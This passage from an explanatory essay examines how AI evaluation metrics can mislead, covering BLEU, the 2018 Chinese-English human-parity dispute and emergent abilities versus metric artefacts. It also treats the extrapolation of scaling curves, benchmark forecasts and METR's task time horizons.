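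Large gains in BLEU were also informative. The best published scores on a standard English–German news test rose from about 21 in 2014 to 28 in 2017 and 35 in 2018, and a 14-point rise on one test is much harder to attribute to a lucky choice of words than a one-point rise. Over the same years, neural networks displaced the older statistical systems, and WMT's human judges came to prefer the neural systems.

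But even if BLEU compares similar systems well, relying on it can lead researchers away from different methods. Callison-Burch and colleagues listed several projects that had failed to raise BLEU scores but that they thought human judges should re-evaluate. One had tried to get systems to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, the problem Bar-Hillel had illustrated with the box in the pen. Translating one such word correctly can fix the meaning of a sentence while adding only a few matching n-grams.

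### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. They based this claim on human ratings rather than BLEU, on which the system scored only about 28 out of 100. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The system and a new set of professional translations both averaged about 69, while the reference translations that WMT had supplied for the same articles averaged about 62.

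Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. That is a weak standard unless the raters are good, because careless ratings add noise and make real differences harder to detect. But they published their data and translations, so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave professional translators the same translations and asked whether the machine or human version was better. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they chose the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they judged the accuracy of whole documents, they chose the machine version 37% of the time and the human version 52%. They preferred the human version for fluency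 in both cases, by 51% to 32% on sentences and 50% to 22% on documents. A sentence can read well alone but be wrong in context, for instance if it gives a company a different name from the one used two lines earlier.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test. Half of its roughly 2,000 Chinese sentences came from English articles that had been translated into Chinese for the competition, so the system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On the sentences first written in Chinese, Toral and colleagues found the human translations significantly better than the system's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

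The Microsoft result was a real achievement, and the raters recorded a tie on the question they were asked. But each feature of the test that the critics changed had been helping the machine. WMT has since changed its own tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 test used whole documents, all originally written in the source language.

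### Machines that outrank the reference

Even under these stricter conditions, machine translations have ranked above many of the human ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports where WMT's MQM annotators ranked the human reference among the competing systems. A reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the references ranked second for Japanese–Chinese and eighth for English–Spanish, and the two for English–German ranked sixth and ninth. In 2025, human evaluators judged 15 language pairs and placed the human translation in the top group for only six. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google.

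These results show that machines beat particular human translations, some of them poor. As with the human baselines in the last section, much depends on who did the work. Between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. The 87% figure is for a 2023 Chinese–English reference that ranked 12th of 16. Overall rankings can also hide the fact that humans and machines are better at different things. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes systems that were more accurate than the human reference but clearly less fluent, so the old complaint that machine translation is fluent but unreliable no longer fits.

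BLEU is seriously flawed as a measure of systems that translate better than the reference. If the reference contains a mistake and the system corrects it, the correction lowers the system's score. A higher score was at least some evidence of better translation while systems were worse than the reference, but a system that is better than the reference can lose points by becoming more accurate.

The systems' high ratings don't show that translation is solved, because the test texts may have been too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that in 2024 human annotators almost always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points out of 100. WMT then began choosing harder documents. For *North Small Translate* (2026), Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues had people mark one strong system's errors on both the 2024 and the 2026 texts. The share of passages with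 a major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0% overall, and from 23% to 37% for German, although it fell for Korean. The exact change is uncertain because the two rounds used somewhat different annotators, but an error rate as high as the German one would still be a serious problem for someone who needs a document translated.

### Replacing BLEU

Most researchers who compare leading systems now use learned metrics. Two of the best known, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on translations that people have rated. They take in the original text, the system's translation and usually a reference, and predict the rating. Because they learn from ratings, they can score a paraphrase highly even when it shares few words with the reference. Other researchers ask a large language model to list a translation's errors and grade it, often without a reference.

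Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared these methods on about 24,000 machine-translated passages that people had rated. For two translations of the same passage, they checked whether each metric matched people's ratings of which was better, or that the two were equally good. A language model used as a judge matched 51% of the time, xCOMET 45% and a variant of BLEU 44%. Random guessing among the three outcomes would usually do worse, and no metric could reach 100% because human ratings of single passages are noisy. xCOMET's advantage over BLEU was still surprisingly small.

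The choice of metric can decide which product looks better. In the same work, xCOMET scored Google Translate at 80.8 and Cohere's new system at 80.6, while a language-model judge scored them at 68.2 and 83.6. The judge scored harder texts, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the gap grew to 15 points. Cohere had also trained its system partly with a language-model judge, which is a reason to collect human ratings as well.

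Learned metrics can also depend on surface wording, as BLEU does. Kim and colleagues kept each translation the same, altered its reference, and recorded how far the score fell. They either scrambled or deleted letters in 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference, or reversed its meaning by adding or removing a negation. The metrics reacted mainly to the letter changes. A metric that compared meanings should react mainly to the negation, and one that checked everything against the original text should react to neither change.

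| Metric | Average fall after typing errors | Average fall after a reversed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| chrF (counts shared runs of characters) | 19.7 | 5.3 |
| xCOMET | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| MetricX | 8.1 | 1.2 |

The three metrics use different scales, so only the two figures within a row can be compared. Heavy typing errors can make a reference hard to read, which may justify part of the difference. But the two learned metrics show much the same imbalance as simple character counting, and the same weakness led to the score of 0.52 for "The cat did sit on the mat".

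At WMT in 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges later placed it considerably below the best systems. The organisers' earlier paper, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), had warned of this kind of problem. Some systems generate many translations and use a metric to choose among them, which can raise their scores on similar metrics by more than it improves the translations.

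WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all the systems except obvious outliers, instead of first using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. It also changed where references come from. In 2002, machine translations were judged by how close they came to human ones. Any references for the 2026 texts are machine translations that people have corrected, or ones selected and reviewed automatically, according to the instructions for WMT's metrics task. Early signs favour the corrected versions. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the entries, and translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, against 13.3 for those that people wrote from scratch. No human ratings were used in the ranking, so the judge may favour text that resembles machine output.

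## Can the choice of metric make the same progress look smooth or sudden?

BLEU gives a translation partial credit for each run of words it shares with the reference, but many tests of language models give none. Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if all of it is right and 0 otherwise. In the early 2020s, several research groups noticed that scores on some tests stayed near zero or chance while models grew many times larger, and that the scores then rose steeply. Some researchers concluded that large models gain abilities suddenly. Others thought the models had been improving steadily and the scoring had hidden the improvement.

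### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the examples that started the dispute. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, but the dispute about metrics concerns the sudden jumps.

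In most of the examples, a model was given a few solved problems in its prompt and then a new one. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. Scores for LaMDA, a family of models from Google, made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, three families of models did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but far better at 70 to 280 billion. Some ways of using a model also seemed to help only above a certain size. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering, for example, improved its results on word problems only at around 100 billion parameters.

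A flat curve of this kind can mislead people about a method's prospects. GPT-3's developers tested whether the model could tell if a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and the developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM kept that design and later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

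Wei and colleagues accepted that an ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had not. They also raised the main objection to their own evidence, that scoring long answers by exact match could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near the bottom. But they thought the objection explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

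### How a steady gain becomes a jump

Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*ᴸ. For a 50-token answer, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99 moves exact match from 0.5% to 7.7% to 60.5%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5.

How much a gain in per-token accuracy raises exact match depends on the model's starting accuracy. The slope of *p*ᴸ is *L* · *p*ᴸ⁻¹, which for long answers is tiny until *p* gets close to 1. With 50-token answers, going from 90% to 91% per token adds 0.4 percentage points to exact match, while going from 98% to 99% adds 24.

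*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combined this calculation with the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss is ℓ bits per token, *p* is 2^(−ℓ) and exact match is 2^(−*L*ℓ). The table shows an imaginary family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per token (bits) | Tokens correct | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
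|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 76% | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 87% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 93% | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 97% | 84% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 92% | 42% |

A plot of the last column would look flat at first and then rise sharply, even though the loss halves at every step. Small tests exaggerate the effect. The second model gets about one 50-token answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a 500-question test, and a reader might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

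The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge is false. Suppose two models each get 90% of tokens right. If the first model's errors are independent, it gets 0.5% of 50-token answers completely right. If the second gets every token wrong in a tenth of its answers and none wrong in the rest, it gets 90% of answers completely right. Average token accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many whole answers are right.

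Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump through a threshold instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the reported score as P(*Z* > τ), where *Z* is a continuous measure of performance and τ is the level that counts as success. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer on a two-option question might rise from 40% to 45%, then 55% and 60%. The test would mark the first two answers wrong and the last two right. The total score jumps, though, only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same size. Otherwise it rises gradually.

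### Testing the explanation on real models

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped at the largest sizes. The same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to get the right answer.

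They also kept exact match but generated more test questions. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and scores fell with answer length roughly as *p*ᴸ predicts. This is the more convincing result because it can't come from switching to more lenient scoring. But four models are very few for telling a smooth curve from a sudden one, especially as the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

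Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metrics produced the jumps reported on BIG-Bench. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed any sign of a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. That figure would be weaker evidence that the choice of metric matters if those two metrics also produced most of BIG-Bench's scores. But Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Some jumps may also have occurred by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which one could appear.

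Finally, they created jumps on purpose by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Another set of networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters, but their progress seemed to jump when an answer counted only if three characters in a row were right. The researchers knew of no earlier report of sudden abilities in image models.

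These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular one. The paper states in its limitations section that it does not claim language models are incapable of emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he spoke to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." His evidence supports the narrower claim in the paper.

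### Gains that look small near 100%

Percentages can also make steady progress seem to slow down. A score can't go above 100%, so as a model approaches that limit, its gains in percentage points have to shrink. One way to correct for this is to use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% means even odds, or a logit of 0. Each increase of 1 in the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Five models at logits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3, so a chart of the percentages flattens while a chart of the logits is a straight line. Near the top, each increase of 1 in the logit divides the share of wrong answers by nearly the same factor, from 12% to 5% to 2%.

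The logit also helps explain the earlier 50-token example. Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors and increases the logit by 0.75, while raising it from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the remaining errors and increases the logit by 1.65. The large jump in exact match therefore came partly from multiplying 50 probabilities and partly from a bigger improvement in the model.

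Errors in the answer key can distort the logit correction. Suppose three models would answer about 88%, 95% and 98% of questions correctly, which puts them 1 logit apart, but 6% of the answers in the key are wrong and the models never match those. They would score about 83%, 90% and 92%, and the steps between their logits would shrink to 0.58 and 0.34. Progress would seem to slow even on the logit scale, because the logit is calculated as if a flawless system could score 100%, when the errors limit it to 94%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of this noise ceiling, especially for scores close to it.

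### Partial credit that nobody wants

A partly correct answer is useless to many people who use language models. Jason Wei's reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The only useful answer is 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little point in giving it credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

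Edit distance illustrates the second point. If the right answer is 5,000 and each digit is a token, then 9,000 has one wrong digit and 4,999 has four. Edit distance therefore ranks 9,000 as much better, although it is off by 4,000 and 4,999 is off by only 1. A smooth curve in edit distance shows that the outputs are getting closer to the right string of digits, but the model may not be getting better at estimating the sum.

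The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) makes a related argument with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once the athlete can jump about a metre. The threshold causes the sharp rise, but the rise is also real, since the athlete can now clear a hurdle they couldn't clear before. The post argues that much reasoning is like this, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows.

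According to these replies, exact match can turn gradual improvement into a jump, but that doesn't make the jump an illusion. If people can use only complete answers, a model whose exact match rises from 1% to 60% has become useful over that range, even if its accuracy per token improved steadily. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute for exact match would be very valuable if it helped predict the score people care about.

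He also disputes that a smooth substitute metric always exists. On a BIG-Bench task where models turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss on the correct answer dropped abruptly at a certain model size. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the critique had not fully refuted emergence.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, so comparing by size alone doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the amount of training text. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same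 loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and on a Chinese counterpart of each, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. (The loss uses natural logarithms, so this is about 3.2 bits per token.) This threshold doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

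The researchers then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous metrics, the probability that a model gave to the right option and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as the mirage argument would predict, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without any learning about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that always chooses option A with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated, but neither has learned to link questions to answers. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of the ability that the test is meant to measure.

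They applied the same reasoning to the rescored LaMDA results. In their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks, so the ability still appeared only at the largest size. They had to guess how Schaeffer and his co-authors had scaled the Brier score, but the guess is reasonable because otherwise one small model would have had an implausibly good score.

The loss on the right answer can mislead in the same way. A model that has learned only that the answer will be one of four letters can raise the probability of the right letter from almost nothing to 25%. The smooth curve would be genuine, but it would show the model learning what an answer looks like. Du and colleagues note that, in an earlier study of BIG-Bench, the loss on right and wrong options fell together for most of training and separated only near the end. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025)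 describes this as a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a baseline for the task.

Du and colleagues found, though, that scores stay flat while loss is above the threshold and climb gradually, rather than jumping, once it falls below. This supports the claim that an ability can be absent over a long stretch of progress, but gives less support to the idea that abilities arrive all at once. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models of several sizes that learned to recall and continue sequences of numbers. Larger models gained each ability after fewer training examples, but models of every size gained it at about the same loss.

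### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, with Schoelkopf and other colleagues, later found a further problem with continuous metrics. Their 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right answer among everything it could write next. The software then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options. Finally, it marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

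At each stage the team measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage. After the division by the listed options, only about 40% of questions were above that level, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the share further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the wrong options.

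In an invented multiple-choice example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. The right answer has the largest share of the probability given to the four options, 40%, so the model is scored correct. A larger model gives the right answer 20%, one wrong option 25% and the other two 5% each. The probability of the right answer has increased tenfold, but its share has fallen to 36%, and the larger model is scored wrong because one wrong option is now more probable.

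Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes not at all. These results complicate the simple version of the mirage argument. The probability of the right answer rises with compute on most questions, but a multiple-choice test measures whether the model gives that answer a higher probability than the other options, and the difference can change irregularly even when measured on a continuous scale.

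### Smooth averages made of sudden changes

A smooth curve can hide sudden changes. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at different times, its average score will rise smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens often. Their method splits changes in the loss by the directions in which the model's parameters move during training, then groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and on English text, the groups showed sudden improvements in particular skills that were not visible in the overall loss.

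The average score on a test can also stay flat as models grow, even while their results on easy and hard questions are changing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions of six BIG-Bench tasks by difficulty and scored each group with a version of the Brier score. Before the apparent jump, results on the hardest questions got worse as models grew and then recovered, while results on the easiest ones improved, slipped and then improved again. Opposite changes like these can cancel out in the average.

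Chance can also make progress look sudden. Training starts from random values, and researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump is luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The training examples went up to length 35, and the test used length 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that learned to handle the longer sums and one that largely failed.

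Suppose a successful model scores 90%, a failed one scores 10%, and the chance of success rises with model size, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% across four sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size could see 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. Another researcher could, by chance, see the jump at the second size.

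When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, the two groups remained. Both sides were therefore partly right. The difference between models that could do the task and models that couldn't was real, but the chance of getting a successful model changed gradually with size, and some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

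Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for MMLU the team made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each at random, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near 0% and others 25% or more. With the same mixture, all copies of a model three times the size scored around 25% or above. Guessing would score 25%, and the copies near zero had failed to give answers in the required form. The scores therefore mainly reflected whether a model could answer in the multiple-choice format, which makes them weak evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

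*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous properties of a single model's output during training, including word length and vocabulary composition, and found that they changed abruptly at the same point. These measures have no pass/fail threshold, so the choice of metric is unlikely to explain the change. However, the models were small, and a sudden change during one model's training doesn't necessarily produce a jump between finished models of different sizes.

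By 2026 few specialists defended either extreme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported jumps but not all of them, and that nobody yet knows which ones reflect a real change inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checks to run before claiming a jump, such as grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump.

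### Choosing a scale

A transformation that always turns a higher score into a higher number, such as the logit, can't change the order of the models. It changes only the distances between them, and so the shape of the curve. For example, if accuracy per token rises steadily and exact match follows *p*ᴸ, the jump in exact match needs no further explanation. But if a plateau at the level of guessing remains under several continuous metrics, all-or-nothing scoring can't be its only cause.

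Replacing exact match with accuracy per token is a bigger change, because the two can rank models in opposite orders. A model that gets 91% of tokens right, with its errors scattered at random, will get fewer than 1% of 50-token answers entirely right. A model that gets 90% of tokens right, with all its errors in a tenth of its answers, will get 90% of answers entirely right.

Which scale is closest to the goal depends on what people do with the output, so we can't determine it from the mathematics alone. A translator who corrects a machine's draft cares roughly about the number of wrong words. If accuracy per word rises from 95% to 99%, the translator has one word in a hundred to fix instead of five, and each improvement along the way saves some time. A clerk who uses software to copy 20-digit account numbers needs every digit to be right, because a number with 19 correct digits is no more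 useful than one with none. The same gain in accuracy per digit raises the share of usable numbers from 36% to 82%.

People can disagree about how much the same improvement on a test is worth. When accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, a company that sells correct answers has about 3% more to sell, while a company that pays someone to deal with each wrong answer cuts that cost by about 60%.

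## Can a smooth curve be extended to show that a method will reach its goal?

A large language model is too expensive to train several times, so developers usually train small ones first and extend the curve through their results. Forecasters also extend curves through published scores. Even when a method's early scores lie close to a smooth curve, they are very little help in predicting where its scores will level off, which may be below 100%.

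### Two curves with the same start

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. A simple formula for such a curve is

score = *K* / (1 + *e*^(*a* − *t*)),

where *t* is time, *K* is the ceiling and *a* is the time at which the score reaches half of *K*. The table compares an imaginary method that has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 5 with another that has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 4.643.

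| Time | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 1.80% | 1.79% |
| 2 | 4.74% | 4.65% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 67.6% |

Far below the ceiling *K*, *e*^(*a* − *t*) is much larger than 1, so the score is almost exactly *K* · *e*^(*t* − *a*). Halving *K* would halve this score, and so would moving the midpoint *a* later by about 0.69. Early scores therefore can't be used to tell a low ceiling with an early midpoint from a high ceiling with a late one.

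At time 2 the curves are less than a tenth of a point apart. A test would need about 200,000 questions to make that gap twice as large as the usual sampling error. At time 3 it would need about 12,000, which is still more than most benchmarks have. At time 5 a test with 500 questions is enough, but by then the weaker method is already slowing down. The results that best identify a ceiling come from the very slowdown the forecaster wanted to predict. Real forecasts are harder because the growth rate is also unknown and the scores may not follow this formula.

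Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem when they estimated the difficulty of various benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. On the newest benchmarks, nearly every model was still on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. Their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks were very uncertain and, they thought, probably too high.

### From compute to loss to score

Early attempts to predict test scores directly from a model's size or training compute often gave noisy results, so many researchers now predict scores in two steps. They first fit a curve to the losses of small models and extend it to the compute planned for the large one. Then they fit a second curve relating the small models' losses to their test scores, and use it to turn the predicted loss into a predicted score. The second step makes sense because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores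 whatever their size, as Du and colleagues found. Some teams use the loss on a task's answers instead of on general text.

In the best case, the second curve has a simple form,

*y* = *a* · *e*^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the test score, *x* measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Suppose that *x* is the loss in bits and that the small models fit *y* = 1 − 0.05 · 2ˣ. A model with a loss of 4 bits would score 20%, and one with a loss of 3 bits would score 60%. If the irreducible loss is 2 bits, even an endlessly large model would score only 80%. If it is 1.5 bits, the limit is 86%.

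That limit depends on two fitted curves, both extended beyond the data, and the second may bend where nobody has trained a model yet. If the small models all have losses above a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found for MMLU, the second curve will be flat at chance level, and extending it will predict chance-level performance for the large model too.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often the simple form works. Across 46 tasks from an earlier study, scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extend.

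The choice of held-out text also mattered. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the horizontal axis showed loss on C4 text. When it showed loss on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

Lourie and colleagues then compared two studies that shared ten tasks and several training collections. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which had set the test up differently. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Someone who had seen only that study might have concluded that scale didn't help with such questions.

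The 39% figure counts only tasks that fit the simple formula, and larger models may still improve on the other 61%. A task on which scores jump, for example, doesn't fit the formula even if every large model does well. The evidence also comes from only two projects, and the models re-evaluated from one of them had at most a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques may make such predictions more reliable. For now, they advise checking that the curve holds for the task and set-up in question before extending it.

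### How past forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted future benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. By June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, close to what they had predicted for 2025.

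On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered both this result and the one on MATH very unlikely. Their forecasts were closer on two tests of image and video recognition. The contest's software limited how widely a participant could spread a forecast, which may have made the MMLU miss look worse than it was. But one participant thought a wider forecast for MATH would almost certainly have missed anyway.

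At the time of the contest, the published results on MATH came from GPT-2, after further training on such problems, and from GPT-3, given a few examples. Researchers then found that models did much better if they wrote out their reasoning, and better again if they produced many solutions and took the most common answer. No one could have predicted either technique from a curve through the earlier scores. The forecasters were at about time 2 in the invented example, and the method they were forecasting was about to change.

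Later forecasts were often better. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the scores for mid-2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared a survey's forecasts for 2025 with the actual scores. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%. On Cybench the forecast was 20 points too low.

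These errors were mostly underestimates, but Dostert's forecast for translation and Simon's for chess were far too optimistic. None of the contests tested a forecast of a method's ceiling, and whether the method will ever reach its goal depends on that ceiling. To predict next year's score, a forecaster only has to extend the curve a short way.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Measuring performance in units with no maximum avoids a ceiling of 100%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the resulting chart and quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

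*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person a second or so. One task, which took about three seconds, was to choose which of four file names belonged to a shell script. The longest took eight hours or more, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks without such attempts. Each model tried each task about eight times.

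The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = σ(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time people took, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount whether the original task took a minute or an hour.

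OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a model with o3's 50% horizon and an 80% horizon five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86, and the formula gives the success rates below.

| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 99% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
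| 8 hours | 22% |

With so few tasks, the 99% figure in the first row comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from measurement. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. With the same 50% horizon, that curve predicts 99% success at about 96 seconds instead of 32, and only 5% at eight hours. The horizon at very high reliability is therefore nearly as hard to identify from these data as the ceiling of an S-curve is from its first few points.

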